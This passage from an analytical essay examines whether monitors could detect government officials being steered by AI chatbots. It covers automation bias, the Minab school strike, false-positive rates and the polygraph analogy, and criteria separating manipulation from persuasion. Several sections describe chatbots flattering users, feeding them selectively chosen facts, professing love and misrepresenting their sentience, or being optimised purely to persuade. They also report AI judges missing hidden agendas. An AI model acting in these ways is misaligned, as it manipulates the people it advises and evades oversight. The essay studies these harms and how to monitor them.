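Experiments on automation bias give some idea of what such a test would find, though few involve officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They tested whether people deferred more to a prediction from an algorithm than to the same prediction from a human expert, and found no evidence that they did.

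The result is reassuring only about whether officials defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. An official who followed both without checking either would show no difference between them. The civil servants also took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, so they may have been warier of algorithms than usual. The study also predates current chatbots, which can produce arguments for their recommendations.

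Experts seem less prone to automation bias than other people when the task matches their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on such tasks, and the few studies that found the bias under those conditions found a much weaker effect. Several of the other studies recruited online workers who wanted to finish as many tasks as possible and had no stake in the answers.

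This suggests that officials would catch more errors than most experiments imply. But officials rushing to clear routine applications are much like online workers who want to finish quickly, and organisations are likely to give AI systems that kind of work.

Override rates also depend on how much work an override takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An office that requires a written reason for each override, but none for an approval, would therefore probably lower its override rate without changing anybody's opinion of the system.

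People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors in that experiment. But when Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets and members of the public deliberately wrong advice about aircraft, neither beliefs about AI nor familiarity with it measurably predicted who followed the advice, so enthusiasm for AI is again a poor guide to who will accept errors.

The wrong recommendations in the study worked like planted errors. At the study's estimated rates, the cadets would follow about 3 out of 40 wrong recommendations and the public about 7. Both groups did the task with nothing at stake and no backlog, so an office that missed 30 out of 40 planted errors would be doing much worse than inexperience could explain.

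### Anthropic's code

Almost any warning sign based on how much an organisation uses AI would flag Anthropic. The company reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

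These figures measure who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do, so they are evidence of reliance on a very large scale but not of capture. Engineers can also run code and reject it if it fails, while most policy advice can't be tested this way. An AI that wrote only one document a year could steer a company much more if that document set the company's research plan and nobody questioned it.

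The 45-fold increase is a better reason than the 90% to ask how well the work is checked. An engineer now contributes in a day what would have taken about nine working weeks in 2024, and a person probably couldn't read all of it closely. Anthropic may have good automated checks instead. An outsider could find out by asking how many deliberately planted faults the whole process catches, including both human and automated checks. If many got through, that would be evidence of automation bias. Showing capture would require evidence that the company kept following Claude even when this conflicted with the company's own aims.

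### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so what is known comes mainly from unnamed officials, who have given journalists three different explanations.

The first is outdated intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible and traced the strike to old targeting data. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate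 entrance for the school.

Some American analysts recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports.

In the second account, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that information on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

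The third is over-reliance on AI. In September American media reported that Pentagon investigators had listed it among the causes. According to 凤凰网, some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

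*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) directly challenges the third account. It cites former military officials who said that the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. An AI comparison of old and new satellite images, or a simple internet search, might have prevented the strike. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. However, Albergotti wrote in March, six months before the reports about what staff had expected of Maven.

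The accounts are more consistent with each other than the headlines are. The record was old, the correction was in another system, commanders skipped the warnings, and some staff assumed that the software would catch whatever they missed. Albergotti's sources contradict the claim that AI picked the school, but not the claim that people trusted it to do a check it was not doing. That would be a familiar form of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it.

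Outsiders cannot tell how much each failure contributed. Cohen reports that by early July the Defense Intelligence Agency had not received the usual request for a full review of the strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to the inquiry's interviews. The people describing the causes also have something to gain, because a software failure would make commanders look better and a data failure would do the same for Palantir.

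The signs described earlier in this section would have given mixed results. One was visible. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, lists staffing cuts and a gutted civilian-protection office among the causes. But counting overrides would have misled a monitor, because commanders who bypass a computer's warnings appear to be exercising independent judgement, and in this case the warnings were right. A much better test would have been to plant, before the war, some targets whose records were known to be out of date. This would have exposed the problem whether the fault lay with Maven, the database or the people using them.

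None of these accounts describes capture, because commanders wanted many targets quickly and the system helped provide them. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory", which is the closest thing to the drift that Bollinger and colleagues describe. A system that is very good at producing targets can make the number of targets seem like the goal. The case would begin to look like capture if commanders had concluded that the strikes were not helping to win the war, but had continued at the same pace because the system kept proposing more targets.

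## How many false alarms would such monitoring raise?

If capture is rare, a monitor who screened thousands of office-holders for it would mostly flag people who were not captured, even with an indicator much better than any described so far.

### What a flag means when capture is rare

Suppose a monitor checks 5,000 ministers, senior officials and other office-holders using an indicator with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. These figures are invented, and probably generous. If 1 in 1,000 office-holders is captured, the group contains five captured people, and the indicator flags four of them. It also flags 5% of the other 4,995, which is about 250 people. A flagged person therefore has a 4 in 254 chance of being captured, or 1.6%.

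The same calculation works for any group. Let π be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Captured people with a flag make up a share πs of the group, and people with a flag who are not captured make up (1 − π)f. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first share divided by the sum of both:

PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

At a base rate of 1 in 10, the same indicator gives 400 true flags and 225 false ones, and the PPV rises to 64%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through a similar example for AI-text detectors. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written is about 16% if one essay in a hundred is AI-written, and 95% if half are.

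A flag multiplies the odds of capture by s/f, which is 16 here, so it raises odds of 1 to 999 only to 16 to 999. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above about 6%.

The number of flags would not show whether anyone in the government had been captured. The monitor would raise about 250 flags on average if nobody had been and about 254 if five people had, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 15.

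### Adding a second test

One remedy is to test the flagged people again, as doctors follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American review of lie detectors, explains that if a person must fail both tests and the tests' errors are independent, the sensitivities multiply and so do the false-positive rates. Two tests like the one above would then have a joint sensitivity of 64% and a joint false-positive rate of 0.25%.

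The table applies this to the 5,000 office-holders. Its last row covers a monitor who instead flags anyone with at least one of six signs.

| Rule for flagging | True and false flags at 1 in 1,000 | True and false flags at 1 in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One indicator | 4 true, 250 false | 400 true, 225 false |
| Two independent indicators, both positive | 3 true, 12 false | 320 true, 11 false |
| Three independent indicators, all positive | 3 true, 1 false | 256 true, 1 false |
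| Any one of six independent indicators | 5 true, 1,323 false | 500 true, 1,192 false |

Three independent indicators would work well even at the low base rate, although they would miss nearly half of the captured people. But it is hard to find indicators whose errors are independent. An energy minister who is short of time during a power shortage may send AI drafts unaltered, see fewer advisers and panic when her chatbot is unavailable. These would look like three separate signs of capture, even though time pressure caused all of them.

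Suppose that half of the 250 people wrongly flagged by the first indicator are overworked, and that overwork also triggers the second. Both indicators would then flag about 125 of them instead of 12, and the PPV would be at most 3%. A monitor would do better to pair indicators that have different innocent explanations. Overwork could explain unaltered drafts, but it would hardly explain why the minister wants her chatbot to have access to the ministry's payments.

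Signs seem to occur together in people harmed by chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who reported psychological harm. In every case the chatbot had professed romantic love or strong friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. This suggests that the two patterns would be highly sensitive to such harm. But their false-positive rate depends on how often contented users have similar conversations, which the study did not examine.

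### The precedent of polygraph screening

The polygraph records bodily responses such as breathing and blood flow while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy used it to look for spies among staff at its national laboratories, and asked the National Research Council to assess the method. The Council found that examiners using polygraphs could tell lies from truth at well above chance when they asked about a specific event, such as a crime. But it judged polygraphs too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees (National Academies, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening*, 2002).

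The National Research Council summarised the problem with a "false positive index", the number of innocent people a test flags for each guilty person it catches:

index = (1 − π)f / (πs)

For the 5,000 office-holders at the low base rate, the index is 250 divided by 4, or about 62.

The index depends on how well the test separates liars from truthful people, which the Council measured with an accuracy index, A. A is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person. An A of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an A of 1 is perfect. Examiners can still choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a fail. A lower cut-off catches more liars but also flags more truthful people.

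The Council assumed that both groups' results follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, at an A of 0.90, a cut-off that catches 80% of spies also flags about one innocent employee in six. Among 1,000 employees including one spy, it would flag about 166 innocent people and catch an average of 0.8 spies, or about 208 innocent people flagged for each spy caught. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review, gives this ratio for other cases.

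| Base rate | Cut-off that catches 80% of spies | Cut-off that catches 50% | Cut-off that catches 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 70 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The base rate matters far more than the quality of the test. Moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies the index by about 1,000, while replacing a good test (0.90) with one barely better than guessing (0.60) raises it only from 208 to 741. The Council warned against taking the exact figures literally, but expected their orders of magnitude to hold under any credible assumption about the curves. It also thought real polygraph screening was very unlikely to reach 0.90.

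The same test can be useful in an investigation and nearly useless in screening, because a much smaller share of the people screened are guilty. With an A of 0.80 and a cut-off that catches half of the guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty if half of the people tested are, but only 0.4% if one in 1,000 is. Similarly, evidence that a supplier had secretly biased a particular chatbot would raise the base rate of steering among ministers who use it, so the same behaviour would be much stronger evidence of steering in them than in others.

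Agencies can reduce false positives by setting a lenient cut-off, and several apparently did. Of 8,784 counter-intelligence polygraph tests by the Department of Defense, only 290 (3%) produced a significant response or substantive information. The Council calculated that most serious spies would pass such a test, yet it found that officials widely believed passing cleared a person of suspicion. In the example of 5,000 office-holders, passing would lower the chance that a person is captured from 0.1% to 0.02%, but that chance was already low before the test.

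Defenders of polygraph screening argue that it deters spies and prompts confessions even if its readings are inaccurate. The Council thought this plausible but found little scientific evidence about what produces deterrence. The argument is weaker for monitoring ministers for capture, because a minister does not choose to be captured and may have nothing to confess. Monitoring might deter a company from biasing its chatbot, but only if the monitor could trace a minister's behaviour back to the company.

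### What is the base rate of capture?

Nobody knows how often AI steers leaders or organisations, and the rate could be zero. Even for espionage, the Council could only outline how to estimate a base rate. An analyst would start with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994, then add the spies whom the authorities caught but never disclosed and a guess at the number who were never caught. She would divide the total by the number of people with access to secrets.

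There are no known cases of capture. If a perfect test had cleared all 5,000 office-holders, the base rate among similar people would probably be below 0.06%. But no such test exists, so the absence of known cases could mean either that no leaders are captured or that nobody has noticed the ones who are.

Capture may also be spread less evenly than espionage, because one biased chatbot could steer everybody in a government who relies on it, whereas a spy may act alone. The base rate might be close to zero in most governments and very high in one, so an average of 1 in 1,000 would not describe any of them. This is another reason to check what is known about a government's AI systems before interpreting its ministers' behaviour.

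### Why a rate per conversation is not a rate per person

The nearest thing to a measured base rate is the finding by Sharma and colleagues that about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. It is tempting to read this as the share of users affected, but a heavy user has many conversations. If each one independently carried the same risk, the chance that someone with 1,000 conversations a year (about three a day) would have at least one severe one is

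1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^1,000 ≈ 54%

So the same rate could mean that over half of heavy users have such a conversation every year. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because severe conversations are not independent. A user who believes his colleagues are spying on him will probably raise the subject repeatedly, while most other users never have a conversation like that.

These heavy users would average 0.77 severe conversations each a year. If the affected users had 50 each, only about 1.5% of the group would be affected. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so their data cannot show how severe conversations are spread across users. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. Those could involve 76,000 people or considerably fewer, and none of these figures measures the rate of capture.

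Classifier errors can distort such rates further. Suppose a classifier catches every severe conversation but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 1.3 million conversations, it would flag the 1,000 severe ones and about 13,000 others, or 13 false flags for every true one. Counting every flag as a severe conversation would give a total about 14 times the true number.

Missed cases cannot offset false positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that missed cases can lower a measured rate only by part of the true rate, which is small, while false positives come from the much larger group of harmless conversations.

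The 1% is hypothetical, and the real classifier must have done much better, since it flagged only about 1 in 1,300 conversations in total.

Current tools for recognising covert steering have much higher error rates than 1%. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, and gave half of the answers a hidden agenda such as promoting a product or a political side. They then asked other AI models to judge the answers. When not told what kind of agenda to look for, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of the clean answers and missed 27% of the manipulative ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,300, these error rates would produce about 178 false flags for each true one.

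OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged only 3%, but it missed 52%, so it would still raise about 81 false alarms for each correct one. The older GPT-4.1 made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers told it which agenda to look for, much as polygraph examiners do better when they can ask about a specific event. Newer models may be better judges. But the agendas in these answers were expressed openly in a single exchange, so subtle steering over months of a minister's conversations should be harder to find.

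### When almost everyone is influenced

If a monitor looked for any AI influence at all, the indicator would raise few false alarms but add little information. Even a minister whose chatbot corrects one of her figures would count as influenced. If 95% of office-holders were influenced in this sense, over 99% of the indicator's flags would be correct, but the monitor could be right 95% of the time by assuming that everyone was influenced, without testing anyone.

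Mild distortion would also be nearly universal among heavy users. Sharma and colleagues found each kind of mild distortion in at least 1 in 70 conversations. Under the same assumption of independence, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would expect 14 or more such conversations, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of having none.

A useful indicator has to measure how severe the influence is and how long it lasts. It needs a cut-off somewhere between a minister who lets a chatbot edit her wording and one who follows its advice against her own engineers' findings, but there may be no natural gap between them. Suppose that 200 of the 5,000 office-holders rely on AI too much but could still change their minds, and that the indicator wrongly flags a quarter of them as captured. That group alone would produce 50 false flags, compared with four true ones. Some of those 50 people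 might benefit from a conversation about their habits, but they would not be captured.

Such a broad definition is also easy to misuse. A headline saying that 95% of ministers are "influenced by AI" could be accurate even if none of them were captured.

### What the errors would cost

Acting on flags is worthwhile if missing one captured person would do more harm than mistakenly responding to all the innocent people flagged alongside them. With an index of 62, a missed case must be at least 62 times as harmful as a mistaken response.

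Whether 62 false alarms are acceptable depends largely on the response to a flag. If a flag only leads a private secretary to compare a few of the minister's letters with the AI's drafts, 62 unnecessary checks would be worth making to find one captured energy minister. If it leads to suspension or a public accusation, 62 mistakes could leave a government unable to function. The National Research Council similarly advised agencies to use polygraph results only alongside other information and only as a trigger for further investigation.

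Suspicion can do harm even without an accusation. The CIA at one point had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results. According to a commission whose findings the Council discusses, these officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, with "a devastating effect on morale".

The FBI made both kinds of error in its hunt for Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001. It overlooked Hanssen and wrongly settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, as the source of the leaks. According to CBS News, the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying, seemed to implicate Kelley most. Kelley had broken that case, and then somebody in the government warned the Russians about it.

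Kelley was innocent, but the investigation of him lasted four years and nearly destroyed his life and career, according to CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*. The Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011) adds that investigators followed and interrogated him, and told him he might face a charge that carried the death penalty.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes the initial choice of suspect as understandable. But the FBI became convinced he was guilty even though years of investigation produced no conclusive evidence, partly because some of his behaviour was ambiguous and partly because it believed an "objective and scientific process" had singled him out. It sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a spy without reservation, although several senior managers had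 doubts.

A numerical score for AI capture could easily have the same effect. Once a minister had a high score, her colleagues might start to see ordinary behaviour, such as a cancelled meeting or a change of mind, as confirmation.

The false lead also protected the real spy, Hanssen. The FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees in connection with the search until late 2000. Hanssen's spying contributed to the execution of at least three people and did hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of damage to American intelligence programmes. A false accusation can therefore also lead investigators to miss a real case, because they stop looking elsewhere.

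After the arrest of another spy in 1994, FBI managers proposed random polygraph tests, but the most senior leadership refused, largely for fear of false positives. The Inspector General counts the lack of testing among the FBI's failures, since a test might have deterred Hanssen or perhaps exposed him. The National Research Council calculated that three tests in 15 years, judged by the lenient standard the FBI later used, would probably have missed him. Such tests could still have deterred him if he had overestimated them. Hanssen said that having to disclose his finances would have deterred him most.

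Kelley was eventually cleared because the FBI found the real spy. A minister wrongly accused of capture might not be cleared this way, since there may be no other culprit. She would have to show that she would have made the same decision if her chatbot had advised against it, which is very hard to prove.

Accusing a leader of being steered by AI is attractive to political rivals. South Korea's president faced a taunt of this kind after a single post about Gemini. A rival could also look at the results first and then choose whom to accuse. If each of the six signs has a 5% false-positive rate and the signs are independent, an innocent minister has a 26% chance of showing at least one. In a cabinet of 20 innocent ministers, about five would. Monitors could limit this problem by fixing the indicators and cut-offs in advance and applying them to every party, but a newspaper or an opponent could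 still run its own test.

Fear of such accusations could also make real cases harder to find. Ministers might stop admitting that they use chatbots, or have an aide ask the questions, leaving fewer records to check. Some would stop using a tool that was helping them.

Missing a captured head of government could be far worse than a false alarm, since the influence would last and might affect decisions that nobody could reverse. But governments can limit that damage without identifying who is captured. For the Energy Department's laboratories, another commission recommended relying less on polygraphs and making espionage harder. A government could likewise require a second minister, advised by people who had not used the same AI system, to approve any decision that would be hard to undo. This would protect against a captured minister whom every test had missed, without accusing anyone.

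## Can being steered by an AI be told apart from being persuaded?

Observers can sometimes tell steering from persuasion, but they have to show both that the AI changed what someone decided and that it did so illegitimately. They can rarely show what caused a single decision, although they sometimes can for a long run of similar ones. Showing that the influence was illegitimate is even harder, because philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative and because the most persuasive AI systems mostly supply facts, as a good adviser would.

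### What would she have decided without the AI?

Suppose an energy minister lets data centres jump the queue for grid connections after discussing the question with her chatbot for a month. The chatbot caused her decision if she would have decided differently without it. Nobody can check this, because she made the decision only once, after using the chatbot.

People who study lobbying have the same problem. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that anyone can observe lobbying, but finding influence means estimating what regulators would have done without the lobbying. Like a complete record of a lobbyist's meetings, a complete log of the minister's chats would show what she was told, but not what difference it made.

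"Without the AI" can also mean several things. She might have had no advice, asked a civil servant, or used a chatbot that gave a different answer. If the civil servant would have shown her the same figures, she would have reached the same conclusion without the chatbot, even though its figures convinced her. Anyone who says the chatbot steered her should therefore say which alternative they are comparing it with.

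Experiments get round the problem by comparing groups, but a group result doesn't show what caused an individual decision. Suppose 60 of 100 ministers who use the chatbot approve the scheme, compared with 45 of 100 similar ministers who don't use it. The chatbot then caused at least 15 of the 60 approvals, or 25%. It could have caused as many as 55, if it won over all 55 ministers who would otherwise have refused and put off 40 of the 45 who would otherwise have approved. So the chance that it caused any particular minister's approval is between 25% and 92%, and a larger experiment would not narrow this range. The chance would be 25% if the chatbot never put anyone off. That is a fair assumption for a chatbot with a fixed bias, but not for a sycophantic one, which pushes people both ways.

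### Substitutes for the missing comparison

Timing is more useful for clearing a leader than for accusing one. The South Korean president's office used it to defend him, pointing out that he had made his argument before he posted Gemini's answer. A ministry could routinely collect such evidence by having the minister write down her provisional decision before she opens the chatbot. If her view changed afterwards, the reason could still be something else, such as a phone call or a newspaper article. If it stayed the same, the chatbot did not change her mind, although it might have stopped her from changing it herself.

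If patients who take more of a drug recover faster, the drug probably works, provided they did not choose their own doses. A minister chooses how long she spends with a chatbot, and she will probably spend longest on the decisions she finds hardest, where her view would have moved anyway. A link between the time she spends and how far her view moves is therefore good evidence of the chatbot's influence only when something outside her control changes that time, such as a two-week failure of the service.

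Distinctive content can show where an argument came from. Suppose the chatbot invents a figure for spare grid capacity that appears nowhere else, and the minister repeats it in cabinet. She almost certainly got it from the chatbot, directly or through her staff. But she may have made up her mind first and then asked for supporting arguments. If she reversed her decision once somebody corrected the figure, that would be better evidence that the figure had influenced it.

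The best substitute is random assignment, which researchers have used to study an AI assistant among Pakistani judges. A ministry could apply it to a single leader. Suppose the minister must decide 400 grid applications, and her office draws lots to choose which of two AI assistants briefs her on each one. If she approves 60% of the applications one assistant briefed her on and 45% of the others, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 400 such trials. The office would then know that the choice of assistant affects her decisions, which it could not learn just by watching her.

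This method will show no gap if both assistants favour data centres equally, so the office should also have people brief her without AI on a third group of applications. Officials who work on several files may carry one assistant's arguments into files the other handles. The method also requires many similar decisions, so it cannot help with a decision a leader makes only once, such as whether to go to war.

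### When the leader steers the AI

Leaders' decisions can match a chatbot's advice even when the chatbot has no effect on them, because leaders choose what to ask and a sycophantic chatbot repeats their own views back to them. Suppose 50 ministers favour building data centres and 50 oppose it. Each consults a chatbot that agrees with the person asking 90% of the time, and nobody changes their mind. The ministers' decisions will match the chatbot's advice in 90 cases out of 100, which would look very much like obedience to an observer.

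The persuasion experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose the subject and the side the AI would argue for. Outside an experiment, an official could check for it by asking the chatbot the minister's question again, once in neutral words and once as an opponent of the scheme would phrase it. If the answer changes with the wording, the minister was leading the chatbot.

That would not fully rule out steering by the chatbot, because she might have dropped the plan if it had objected. The flattery changed nothing compared with having no advice, but a candid adviser would have given her a chance to think again. The right comparison depends on what the chatbot replaced, so it matters whether she used to take such questions to a sceptical official.

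### Criteria for manipulation

Even if the chatbot did change her decision, it may simply have persuaded her. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for telling manipulation from persuasion, and all of them have counterexamples.

Some criteria identify manipulation by what the manipulator hides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes an influential version by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Radim Belohrad focuses instead on hidden intent, with manipulators projecting intentions that differ from their real ones. Either version would cover a chatbot whose supplier had secretly told it to favour data centres.

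Most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though both are usually done openly. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, even though buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing. Klenk also notes that a criterion based on intent will miss manipulation by an AI system that has no intentions, or whose intentions no one can read. Burtell and Woodside left intent out of their definition of AI persuasion for much the same reason.

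Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis, since the target of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. If bypassing reason means any influence that isn't rational, the idea also covers dressing up for a job interview. Klenk adds that people often accept what a credible source tells them without thinking it through, and that this is unlikely to be manipulation.

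In a 2025 account that the encyclopedia describes, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons she has. This fits AI persuasion better, because the minister thinks about what her chatbot tells her. However, the account still requires intent, and it is unclear which reasons should count. For example, jobs in her constituency give the minister a reason to support the scheme, but they may not be a reason for the country to want it.

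A third possible way to tell steering from persuasion is to ask whether the influence exploits a weakness. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives a similar definition for AI, covering outputs that exploit cognitive biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.

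Steering is hard to tell apart from persuasion because almost any way of presenting a choice plays on some bias. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than a "10% fatality rate", and a surgeon has to mention one of them first. The encyclopedia's answer compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival off the train. The comparison is convincing when somebody chose the wording for its effect, but it helps less with a chatbot that nobody told how to frame the answer.

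Some writers define manipulation partly by harm to the person's interests. Anne Barnhill's definition requires that the influence make someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in her self-interest. One objection is that people can manipulate others to benefit them, as the surgeon might by quoting only the survival rate to a patient who needs the operation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* notes a possible reply, that many accounts treat the process of manipulation as harmful in itself. But an observer who accepts this reply can no longer use bad results to recognise manipulation. With a minister, it is also unclear whose interests matter, since a decision that helps her career may hurt the public.

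Klenk proposes a criterion for manipulation that doesn't require an intent to mislead. Influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective but its method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the person. Klenk calls this indifference. A video service that recommends whatever keeps people watching would be an example, even if nobody at the company wanted to mislead viewers. Because the criterion depends on the method's purpose, it can apply to an automated system.

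This is probably the most useful of the criteria for AI, but it is hard to apply from outside because the same sentence can be manipulative or innocent depending on why the system produced it. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a benign conversation. A monitor with only the minister's transcripts would lack the most important evidence, which is what the supplier trained or instructed the chatbot to achieve.

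A monitor could instead flag any influence that meets at least one of these criteria. Klenk warns that this approach may produce the false positives of every criterion. Flagging anyone who shows at least one of six behavioural signs carries the same risk.

In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues partly avoided the problem by judging the user's state instead of the influence. This method does not depend on intent, but a person can also reach a false belief through honest advice that turns out to be wrong.

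### Why steering can look like good argument

A careful reader could often spot flattery or emotional pressure in a transcript. The main evidence that AI persuades people mostly by other means comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies chosen at random for each conversation.

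Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in moral terms, did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

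Strategies that led the model to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also traced AI's advantage over expert humans to the amount of information it supplied.

The most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That works out to at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation when it was told to use facts, compared with about two otherwise.

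The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no additional effect from inaccurate claims once they accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy was apparently a by-product of making so many claims. An AI could therefore steer a minister without lying to her, and a fact-checker who found no errors could not rule out steering.

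These conversations meet most tests of honest persuasion, because the model gave people reasons they could weigh. However, the researchers had chosen its side beforehand, from a politically balanced set of issues, and it would have argued for whichever side it was given. Its ability to produce 25 supporting claims was therefore no sign that the side was right, though people who didn't know about the instruction might easily think it was.

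One of the training methods nearly meets Klenk's definition of manipulation. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. In models with public weights, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Although the system chose each reply purely for its effect, a reader of the transcript would find mostly facts and arguments.

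An AI model rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But the ratings cover only what the models said, so they cannot show whether a model left out facts that would have changed the listener's mind.

### Four ministers

The criteria give different results in four cases that a monitor might confuse. In each, the energy minister uses a chatbot and then approves the data-centre scheme.

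| Case | Something hidden? | Reason bypassed? | Weakness exploited? | Interests harmed? | Indifferent to reasons? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sound argument convinces her | No | No | No | No | Depends on the system's design |
| True but selected facts convince her | Yes, if she expects a balanced summary | No | Perhaps her lack of time | Yes, if the missing facts matter | Yes, if the selection serves a fixed conclusion |
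| The chatbot flatters her own plan | Usually not | Partly | Yes, her wish for approval | Yes, if the plan is bad | Yes, if its training rewarded pleasing users |
| Her decisions improve while she stops checking | No | Only as with any trusted source | No | Not so far | Depends on the system's design |

**A sound argument.** The chatbot makes a good case, her engineers confirm the figures, and she changes her mind. The AI caused her decision but did nothing wrong, so a monitor who looked only for a large effect would wrongly accuse her of being steered. If the supplier trained the chatbot purely to win agreement, and a sound argument happened to work best, the influence would be manipulative by Klenk's criterion even though the argument was sound. The chatbot would be like a salesman who tells the truth only because it sells. She would then have a reason to distrust the chatbot next time,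 but not to reverse a decision that her engineers support.

**True but selected facts.** Suppose a leader is judging a scheme, and there are 20 relevant facts in its favour and 20 against. Each favourable fact should multiply her odds that the scheme is a good idea by 1.2, and each unfavourable one should divide them by 1.2. If she starts at even odds and hears all 40, she should end at even odds. If she hears only the 20 favourable facts and takes them for a fair sample, her odds rise to about 38 to 1 (1.2 to the power of 20), or 97%. She has reasoned correctly from what she knows, and a fact-check would find no errors in what she was told.

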